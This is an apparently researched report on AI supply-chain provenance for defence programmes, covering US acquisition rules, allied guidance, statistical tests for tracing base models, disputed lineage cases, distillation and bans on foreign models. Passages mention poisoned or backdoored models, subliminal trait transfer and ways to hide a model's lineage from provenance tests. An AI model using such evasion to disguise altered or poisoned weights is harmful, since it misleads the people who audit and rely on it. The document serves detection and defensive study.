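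This would get security fixes onto the drone sooner. It could also let a replacement base model through as a routine update, unless the team's process requires a stop and review for new models. How far programmes have moved to the construct is unconfirmed. Lugo and Davis (2026) collected acquisition rules in November 2025 for *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, and those rules still relied on the older framework.

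### The Purdue study of acquisition policy

Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, asked whether those rules give a programme office enough guidance to buy AI. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway (the department's main procedure for buying software) and related instructions and guidance, 20 documents in all.

The study's method, policy scenario analysis, follows an imaginary programme through the rules to find situations the rules don't cover. The main scenario was a targeting aid that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, runs on a computer near the front, and recommends targets to a human operator. The comparison case was a flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes from known data without machine learning. If the rules worked for the flight planner but not for the targeting aid, the gap was probably specific to AI.

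They took both programmes through five episodes of the planning phase. In each, they identified the documents the programme had to write, looked up what the rules required those documents to contain, and gave one of three ratings:

- **Explicit:** the rules contain a direct requirement, a named role, a trigger for a decision or specific content.
- **Partial:** the rules call for a relevant document or give general software guidance, but lack the detail to manage the risk consistently.
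- **Absent:** the rules offer no meaningful guidance at that point.

The targeting aid received these ratings:

| Episode | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content on the provenance, labelling or versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance, which a programme may overlook |
| Cyber security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model, software and deployed system |
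| Maintenance | Partial | No standard triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles exist, but no fixed review point |

The traceability episode is the most relevant to provenance. Lugo and Davis found strong rules on general cyber security, including regular assessment of suppliers and tools. But the rules didn't explain how to vet a third-party base model or clearly require a record of which data, training settings, weights and libraries went into each release. If the targeting aid made a bad recommendation, the team might be unable to tell whether a software exploit, poisoned data, an altered model or an untrustworthy supplier had caused it, or to return to a known good version. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight planner.

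The researchers propose a branch of the pathway for AI programmes, with a compulsory annex on training data and a record linking data versions to weights. Such a record would help the drone programme a lot with fine-tuning, but much less with the base model.

One researcher, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so the study did not measure whether another expert would agree. The "partial" rating also covers everything from nearly adequate rules to a vague mention. The study examined what the rules require on paper, and programme offices may do more or less in practice. The central finding still seems sound, because anyone can check whether the listed documents require a provenance record. The September 2026 instruction, which includes procedures on provenance, came too late for the study and may have narrowed the gap.

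### A faster route for low-risk AI

Courtney's paper starts from the opposite complaint, that approval takes too long. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the department to obtain new AI models within 30 days of their public release, which is impossible if an ATO takes three months. Courtney makes nine recommendations, and the main one is a joint certification board with three tiers:

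| Tier | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated scans and benchmarks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review of another service's certification |
| 3 | Targeting, autonomous weapons | Full case for the system's safety and reliability, judged jointly |

Courtney proposes that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) accompany each model so that the receiving service can assess it faster. Courtney would also make red-teaming a compulsory part of evaluation, since a model can pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool. Other proposals include common formats for describing data, contract terms that let every service use a model, and automatic monitoring after deployment.

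Matching the review to the risk makes sense, and the drone detector would probably belong in tier 3. But the tiers sort models by use, while provenance problems in a base model carry over to every system built on it. The same open-weight language model could run a chatbot in tier 1 and an intelligence tool in tier 2. If the 72-hour check is the first time anyone in the department looks at the model, later reviewers may assume that someone has already investigated its origin.

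Courtney expects the services to resist giving up control over testing, and suggests returning control to them if the board misses its own deadlines in its first 18 months. The paper lists its lack of cost estimates as a limitation.

### Section 1513 and what has followed

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence policy act of December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework specifically for AI. The framework must cover supply chain risks such as poisoned data, as well as tampering, theft, insider threats and monitoring. It applies to AI that the department acquires and to everything used to develop it, including source code, weights and training data. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems.

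The department must then write the framework into its procurement regulations, so that contractors have to follow it, and build it as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC. It must also weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI development.

The law applies to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The drone's prime contractor clearly qualifies. The subcontractor's agreement is with the prime contractor, so the regulations would have to extend the duty to it. The publisher of the base model has no agreement with anyone in the chain beyond a download licence, so in practice the contractors would have to answer for a model whose publisher has no obligations to them.

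A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. The policy must cover supply chain attacks, altered models and malicious code in model files. The department also had to report to Congress on its current practices by 31 August 2026. Section 1533 adds a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Courtney expects the framework in June 2027.

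Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, only for a progress update, which Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) dates to 16 June. No published framework has been found, and it is unconfirmed whether the department delivered the update or the August report. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026) noted that the report was still due. Any of these documents may exist without being public.

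The department suspended a large part of CMMC, the scheme Congress had told it to extend, and the scheme's future is now uncertain. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that more than half of about 1,100 respondents to a consultation supported the pause, SC Media reported. Davies wants a scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. Arrington (2026), who launched Fast Track, nevertheless argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*. In October the reform task force outlined short-term and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

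*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill would presumably not cover publishers of small open-weight detectors.

### The March 2026 guidance from eight agencies

While the American framework is pending, programmes can use the joint guidance that warned about the limits of hashes and signatures. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published it in October 2025, and the March 2026 version has the backing of agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It names six types of component and discusses infrastructure and hardware together:

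| Component | Main risks | Main mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor quality, poisoning, exposure of sensitive data | Trusted sources; quarantine and testing before use; cleaning; provenance records |
| Models | Malicious code in files, altered weights, inputs that fool the model | Safe file formats; performance tests; a registry of approved versions; monitoring |
| Software | Vulnerable or malicious libraries | Signatures, scans, an SBOM, minimal permissions |
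| Infrastructure | Weak separation, new communication protocols | Separate management networks, logging |
| Hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up |
| Third-party services | A provider's own weak security, unclear responsibilities | Vendor checks, audit rights and security terms in contracts |

Under the guidance, organisations should also require both an SBOM and an AIBOM. The registry is probably its most useful advice for the drone. If the prime contractor records exactly which model version it tested and approved, nobody can quietly install a different one under the same name.

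The advice to rebuild a model from its published components and verify it with a checksum is less realistic, because retraining rarely produces an identical file. The suggestion to train several models on different data and compare them is sound but expensive and, according to the guidance, may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

The guidance is not binding. Each organisation decides which measures matter most, so two contractors could both follow it and do quite different amounts of checking.

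### Britain and Australia

Britain has moved away from a separate approval decision. Under the old accreditation system, an accreditor examined a project's security documents and approved the system for a set period. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence began replacing this with Secure by Design, which makes the people in charge of a programme responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. Secure by Design's principles include managing the supply chain.

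Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, adds rules for AI that cover the whole life of a system, from planning to use. The ministry published the first part in November 2024. It requires each major defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for AI, and it requires higher-level approval for projects with greater ethical risks.

A British programme manager for the drone would therefore have to keep managing the base model's risks after delivery, even with a certificate. The weakness of this system is that the person who accepts the risk also wants the drone to enter service on time, and so is less independent than an American authorizing official, who can refuse approval without having to answer for the programme's schedule. It is hard to judge whether either system produces better evidence about base models, because neither country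 publishes its review results.

Australia's approval process is closer to that of the United States. Under its *Information Security Manual*, an authorising officer decides whether a system may operate, based on an assessment of its security controls. The Australian Signals Directorate writes both this manual and the AI supply chain guidance, which refers readers to the manual for general security. Australian assessors have official questions to ask about a model's origin, such as how the supplier verified it, but no fixed standard for judging the answers.

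### Speed against scrutiny

The best argument for faster approval is that delay is a security risk, because publicly known flaws remain unfixed while a drone's patches await approval. The war in Ukraine has also shown how quickly opponents adapt, and a detector trained on last year's camouflage may be of little use by the time it receives its authority to operate (ATO). PilieroMazza's *SWIFT to Launch May 1* cites a Defense Innovation Board report that attributed delays in critical software to manual reviews and extensive documentation.

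The January 2026 strategy goes further. Inside Government Contracts (2026) describes a team that can waive requirements not set by law, and predicts that the department will favour speed when it implements section 1513. Courtney quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy offers no evidence for this claim, which may be true for a chatbot that summarises memos but is much harder to defend for a detector that helps choose targets.

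A 30-day target is defensible for ordinary malware, which people often discover within hours or days, but problems in training data can take far longer to find. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before researchers reported the illegal images in it.

A review can be slow without being thorough. The documents that reach an authorizing official can show that a contractor has a policy on suppliers, that staff followed it and that someone signed the form, even if nobody asked who trained the base model. Under self-assessment, the same company may write the policy, judge its own compliance and sign the form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1521 now sets compulsory timelines for authorizing officials' work on cloud software. Unless what they examine also changes,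 officials will review the same documents in less time.

Paperwork still has some value, because a supplier that signs a false statement can face legal action, and good records help investigators after a failure. But it is a poor substitute for inspection when the supplier doesn't know whether its statements are true.

The department could speed up the checks that computers do well, such as verifying SBOMs and hashes and scanning libraries, and use the time saved to review base models. Many programmes build on the same few models, so a central team could investigate each model properly and publish its findings to all the programmes, much as Iron Bank does for containers. But any problem the team missed would affect every programme that relied on its approval.

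## Tracing which base model a model was built from

The prime contractor believes the drone detector was built from Street Detector 1.0 because the subcontractor said so in the AIBOM. Models on public hubs often lack even this record. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face's base model field is optional and unverified, and cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

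A model built from another usually resembles it, and researchers have developed statistical tests to detect the resemblance. A defence programme could use these tests to check a supplier's claim about which base model it used, or to find which of the programme's models were built from one with a newly discovered backdoor.

### Forms of descent

A developer can reuse another model's weights in several ways, or train a new model on the other model's answers:

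| Method | What the developer does | Trace in the weights | Trace in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the base model further on new data | Most weights stay close to the base model's | Similar answers, especially outside the new task |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, usually fine-tuned versions of one base model | Each weight is a mixture of the parents' weights | A mixture of the parents' abilities and habits |
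| Quantization | Compresses a model by rounding its weights | The same weights with small rounding errors | Almost the same answers |
| Pruning | Removes layers or parts of layers, then usually trains the rest further | The remaining parts match parts of the original | Some resemblance, which further training weakens |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs | None, unless the student started from the teacher's weights | The student picks up some of the teacher's answers and style |

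The traces in the weights are strong because independent training runs end up with different weights, even on the same data. One common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*:

*similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)*

Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a copy of the language model Mistral 7B, compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight, with the original and got a score of 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

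A distilled model can get its starting weights from one model and its training data from another. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models made by training Llama and Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. Much of their reasoning style comes from R1, but a test on the weights would find only the link to Llama or Qwen.

### Tests on weights

Interpreting a high similarity score requires a baseline for how similar two independent models can be. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, as they would be if each model's training began from its own random weights. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true, so a very small p-value is strong evidence that the weights are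 not independent.

The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. Each layer of a language model has thousands of these units, each with its own row of weights. Swapping two units, together with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they were, so unit 1 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 of its base model. If two models were trained independently, unit 1 of the first is no more likely to resemble unit 1 of the second than it is to resemble unit 2,000 of the second.

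The simplest version of the test measures the distance between the two models' weights, shuffles the units of one model 99 times, and measures the distance again after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. Getting a smaller p-value this way takes more shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other.
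2. Find the one-to-one matching of units with the highest total similarity.
3. Check whether matched units are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation to a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The rank correlation for a layer with *h* units is:

*r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))*

Here *d* is the difference between a unit's position and that of its match. Suppose a layer has five units, and their best matches in the other model are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, in that order. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models, r would average around 0. To combine the p-values from the layers, the researchers use Fisher's method, which adds up −2 times the natural logarithm of each p-value and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer.

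Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The faster version gave every related pair a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. By contrast, Llama 2 and the first Llama got a p-value of 0.60, although the same company made both.

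The researchers also trained two models on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different data order. The tests showed no sign of a relationship between them. A developer accused of copying a competitor's model therefore shouldn't fail the test just because both used the same public dataset.

The exact p-values depend on some assumptions, including that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has rearranged the units since training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches the two models' units twice, using two different internal signals, and checks whether the matchings agree. Rearranging the units changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It also works layer by layer. Meta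 had announced that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept.

Neither test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If the drone detector and Street Detector 1.0 were both built from some older model, they would still test as related. An investigator would need other evidence, such as release dates or training records, to work out which model, if either, was built from the other.

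### Merges and more distant relatives

Researchers have since extended weight comparison to merges. Suppose one weight is 0.54 in model A, 0.48 in model B and 0.516 in a merged model. If the merge was a simple weighted average, A's share was:

*(0.516 − 0.48) / (0.54 − 0.48) = 0.6*

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes the same calculation on hundreds of thousands of sampled weights at once and finds the shares that fit best. For one merged model, the creator had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply a list of possible parents. When the researchers left out a model's true parent and kept its grandparents, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than the models that were actually merged.

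The tool needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It made no errors on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs, though its makers warn that this is a small benchmark. It could not identify a parent for SOLAR, whose makers had enlarged an existing model from 32 layers to 48, because it can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, look for more distant relationships. For each type of component in every layer, they take the square root of the sum of squared weights. This gives a curve through the model, which they correlate with the curve of another model. On a set of more than 110 pairs, the method distinguished three kinds of pair: independent models, models of different sizes in the same series, and models with a shared base. A match within a series could help identify a model's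 maker even when no weights were copied.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how models process the same input from layer to layer instead of comparing their weights directly. Models from one family tend to follow similar paths, and the paths of derived models stay close to those of their source.

### Tests on answers

A programme that uses a model on a provider's servers can't inspect its weights, but it can compare the model's answers with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this case in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give a suspect model and a candidate parent the same short texts and count how often both predict the same next token. They avoid texts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

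Unrelated models agree fairly often too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are known not to be its ancestors. For each control model, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with the control. The alternative is that it agrees with the candidate more often. The test statistic is a standard one for comparing two proportions:

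*z = (candidate's agreement − control's agreement) / standard error*

The candidate has to beat every control model. Each comparison adds a chance of a false alarm, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With *m* comparisons and an overall error limit of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/m, the next no more than 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

The researchers built two benchmarks from popular Hugging Face models. One has 10 pretrained models and 100 derived ones, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. The other has 57 pretrained and 383 derived models, all with fewer than 1 billion weights. In this setting the tester has to pick the right parent from all the pretrained models. Precision is the share of the test's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of true relationships it finds:

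| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises because the test can then detect smaller differences in agreement, including real ones between models that are alike for reasons other than descent, such as similar training data. A small p-value is evidence that the suspect is unusually similar to the candidate. Concluding that the suspect descends from the candidate requires a further assumption, and adding prompts doesn't make that assumption more reliable.

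The choice of control models matters just as much. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and programming models. A programming model's outputs will naturally match those of another programming model more than those of a general chatbot. The controls therefore have to include unrelated models that do the same job as the suspect model.

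### A worked example

Suppose an investigator gives a suspect model 1,000 prompts. It agrees with a candidate parent on 470 of them (47%) and with an unrelated model on 400 (40%). The average rate is 43.5%, so if the two results are treated as independent samples:

*standard error = √(0.435 × 0.565 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.0222*

*z = (0.47 − 0.40) / 0.0222 ≈ 3.16*

The one-sided p-value is about 0.0008, which would be strong evidence of unusual similarity if the investigator had considered only this candidate from the start.

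If the investigator tried 100 candidates and this was the best match, the corrected threshold is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and 0.0008 fails it. If the 100 tests were independent and none of the candidates was unusually similar to the suspect, the chance of at least one result this good would be about 8%. At the same rates of agreement, 1,100 prompts would have been enough to pass, but the investigator should choose the number in advance, because adding prompts until the result passes would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

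The calculation also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Suppose the suspect agreed with both models on 300 prompts, with only the candidate on 170, and with only the unrelated model on 100. The 300 shared prompts don't help to tell the models apart. If the candidate were no closer than the unrelated model, the other 270 should split roughly evenly:

*z = (170 − 100) / √270 ≈ 4.26*

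This gives a p-value of about 0.00001, which easily passes. The result for the same 1,000 prompts can therefore depend on whether the investigator kept the individual answers or only the totals.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, use prompt-by-prompt differences in this way. Their method removes the candidate most similar to the suspect, tests whether any remaining candidate stands out, and repeats this until none does. The removed models form the set of likely ancestors. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The method suits a programme that needs a short list to investigate more closely.

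### Chat formats and wrong answers

The software around most deployed models adds markers and instructions to the user's text, which can change the next token enough to spoil a comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reran Nikolić and colleagues' test on other models and measured its AUC, the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test achieved 0.988 with raw text, but only 0.556 when each model received text in its recommended format.

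Stemma, a method for tracing a model's source, uses multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the source model answers wrongly but consistently and confidently, giving priority to those on which an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. Correct answers are less useful because many unrelated models also give them. In one trial, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model repeated the source's answer on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the fine-tuned model and 21 for the unrelated one.

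Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Nikolić and colleagues' test found 19.4% at the same error rate. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation.

All these tests work best when the developer isn't trying to hide which base model they used. Someone can change a model's weights without changing its answers much, or train it to answer differently on the kinds of question a known test uses. Using several unrelated tests makes the base model harder to hide, but the lack of a match never proves that a model is original.

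### Checking the drone detector

This is about the easiest case to trace, because the prime contractor has the detector's weights and the subcontractor has named a single base model that anyone can download. The contractor could convert the 8-bit weights back to floating-point numbers and compare them with those of Street Detector 1.0, unit by unit, using cosine similarity. Conversion tools sometimes rescale a unit's weights, but this doesn't affect cosine similarity.

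It is less certain how well the published tests would work, because they were mostly developed for language models. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) is the closest work on images, and it covers models that generate pictures. It achieved an AUC of 0.92 when checking whether a model belonged to a family, but rarely traced models after heavy fine-tuning for a particular style. A detector produces boxes and labels instead of pictures, so a test on its answers might compare which objects two detectors miss, but fine-tuning on military vehicles would change many of those mistakes.

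If the weights matched, the contractor would have good evidence that the subcontractor named the right model or a close relative, but it would learn nothing about the pictures the publisher used.

### Three disputed models

In March 2026 Cursor, an American programming software company, released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a developer then found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in Cursor's interface. The identifier appeared to refer to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with added reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Moonshot staff reportedly also found that Composer 2 split text into tokens exactly as Kimi did.

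Neither clue was conclusive, because a developer can reuse another model's tokenizer without its weights. But eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection. A Cursor executive added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The lineage is the same whatever that share is, though the share is relevant to who deserves credit. Moonshot's Kimi account said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor's use of the model was part of an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor later described the process in a paper. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company started from Kimi's open weights, trained them further on code and then used reinforcement learning.

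In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, an image-and-text model, as their own cheap rival to much larger models. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The team replied that it had borrowed only the tokenizer. The MiniCPM developers then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips and made the same mistakes on them as their own model. They had scanned and labelled those characters themselves and had never published the data. Two members of the Llama3-V team apologised, and the model was withdrawn.

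This evidence was unusually strong because the training data was unpublished, so Llama3-V could not have learned from it legitimately. A defence ministry could similarly protect its own models by keeping a few unusual training examples secret, though a thief might train a stolen model further until it forgot the examples.

The dispute over whether Huawei built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B remains unsettled. In July 2025 an anonymous group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of both models. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. The group's analysis was taken down, and no neutral party could rerun it.

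A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but Chen and colleagues found that this kind of statistic didn't cleanly separate independent models from models in the same series. The correlation may therefore partly reflect similar designs and training methods. A unit-by-unit comparison would be better evidence for either side, because similar methods alone shouldn't put matching units in the same positions.

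### Distillation

Distillation is the hardest form of descent to prove. The student can start from its own random weights, in which case Zhu and colleagues' definition counts it as independent of its teacher. Any resemblance between its answers and the teacher's can have an innocent explanation. For example, DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave its name as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or its training data may have included web pages with ChatGPT conversations.

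The best evidence of distillation is usually in the teacher model's account records, which can show who sent millions of systematic questions, but only the model's provider has these records. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in early 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

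In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies state that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly avoided regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over many providers to escape notice. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but object to its scale here and to the companies breaking the providers' terms of use.

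The advisory matters because the agencies may have intelligence that outside researchers lack, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The first versions of V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, so GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could only have contributed to later updates. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that one particular model was distilled from another.

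The agencies also advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less from them. If this works, some open-weight models may have been trained on deliberately degraded data, and a contractor who fine-tunes one of them would have no record of it.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

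The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. One explanation is that training on the numbers moves the student's weights slightly towards the teacher's, which has a consistent effect on behaviour only if both models started from the same weights. A subcontractor that uses one model to generate training data for another should know which base model each was built from, because filtering the data may not prevent the effect if they share a base.

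According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Moonshot then built Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, on K2. If the agencies are right, Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model whose development relied partly on data from an American one. A weight test could identify the Chinese base model but not the American model that supplied training data, and a ban on foreign models would have to specify which of these connections it covers.

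## Bans on components of foreign origin

Suppose a comparison of weights shows that Street Detector 1.0, the drone detector's base model, is a fine-tune of a Chinese model. Whether an American contractor may keep using it depends mainly on which Chinese company made the original. A US defence law of December 2025 bans AI from DeepSeek and its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, but lets the Secretary of Defense decide about other companies.

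### Four meanings of "foreign"

People who call a component foreign may be talking about its developer's location, its developer's owner, its contributors or the servers it runs on. Each raises a different concern:

| What is foreign | Main concern | How a programme can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's base | A hostile government influences how the developer trains the model | Company records, if the programme knows the lineage |
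| Ownership or control | A foreign owner or government gives orders to a company that looks neutral | Ownership records, government investigations |
| Code contributors | Someone under pressure slips harmful code into a project | The project's history, though names and locations can be false |
| The servers | The operator or its government reads users' data or changes the model | Hosting contracts, network records |

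A component can be foreign in one of these ways but not the others. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based infrastructure. Alibaba trained the original models, but using their weights does not by itself send guests' messages to Alibaba.

A developer's location is also a poor guide to which companies the US government will exclude. The government issued its first order under a 2018 supply chain security law against Acronis, a Swiss-based cyber security company, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

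### What section 1532 bans

Section 1532 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 treats two groups of developers differently. The text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws:

| | "Covered artificial intelligence" | AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | DeepSeek; High Flyer; anyone High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20% | AI companies that are on certain US government lists, domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under unmitigated ownership, control or influence from one of those countries |
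| Defense Department systems | The Secretary must have it removed within 30 days | The Secretary must consider, within 30 days, issuing guidance to remove it if it poses a risk to national security |
| Contractors | May not use it in performing a defence contract | May not use it in performing a defence contract once the Secretary has issued such guidance |

President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, Mondaq notes, so the 30 days ran out on 17 January 2026.

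The definition of covered AI names few companies but includes a broad range of entities connected to them. Funding is one such connection, so a university laboratory with a High Flyer grant would presumably count. Indirect stakes also count, though the text doesn't explain how to calculate them. If High Flyer owned half of a company that owned 40% of a model developer, multiplying the stakes would give it 20% (0.5 × 0.4), just enough for the developer to count.

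The second group includes companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several trade blacklists, and on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies. The Department of Defense (2026) published a new version of the 1260H list in June. The law also covers every AI company domiciled in China, but section 1532 doesn't define "domiciled", so the lists help when a company's domicile is unclear. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but is covered because it is on the 1260H list.

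However, lists can lag behind events. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that the government had added nobody to the Entity List, one of the main blacklists, since the previous October. A new developer with Chinese owners and an office in a third country might therefore not be on any list, and the Secretary would have to determine who controls it.

The ban covers only work on defence contracts, so contractors may use DeepSeek for other work. The text doesn't mention subcontractors, which makes it harder to apply to the drone example, where the subcontractor chose the base model. A prime contractor that installs a banned model is still using it, regardless of who chose it.

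The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for four purposes: scientific research; evaluation, training or testing for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities; and mission-critical functions. The last two could cover almost any weapon. The Secretary must also take whatever steps they consider necessary to reduce the risk.

### Why summaries of the law disagree

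Several summaries describe a much wider ban. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* says that neither the Pentagon nor its contractors may use AI from the four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) includes covered companies in its definition of covered AI, so the ban on them looks automatic. The Congressional Research Service also describes a ban on systems from covered nations. By contrast, GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* mentions only DeepSeek and High Flyer.

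GovWin's summary is closer to the statute's automatic ban. The wider summaries describe what the ban would become if the Secretary issued guidance on every covered company. Qwen, Kimi and most other Chinese models would be banned only through such guidance, so a contractor that relied on the wider summaries would give up models it may legally use, although this is safer than mistakenly using a banned one.

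### How the department has implemented it

We found no public guidance under section 1532 on companies other than DeepSeek and High Flyer. We could not confirm whether the Secretary has issued any, or how thoroughly the department has searched its own systems for DeepSeek models.

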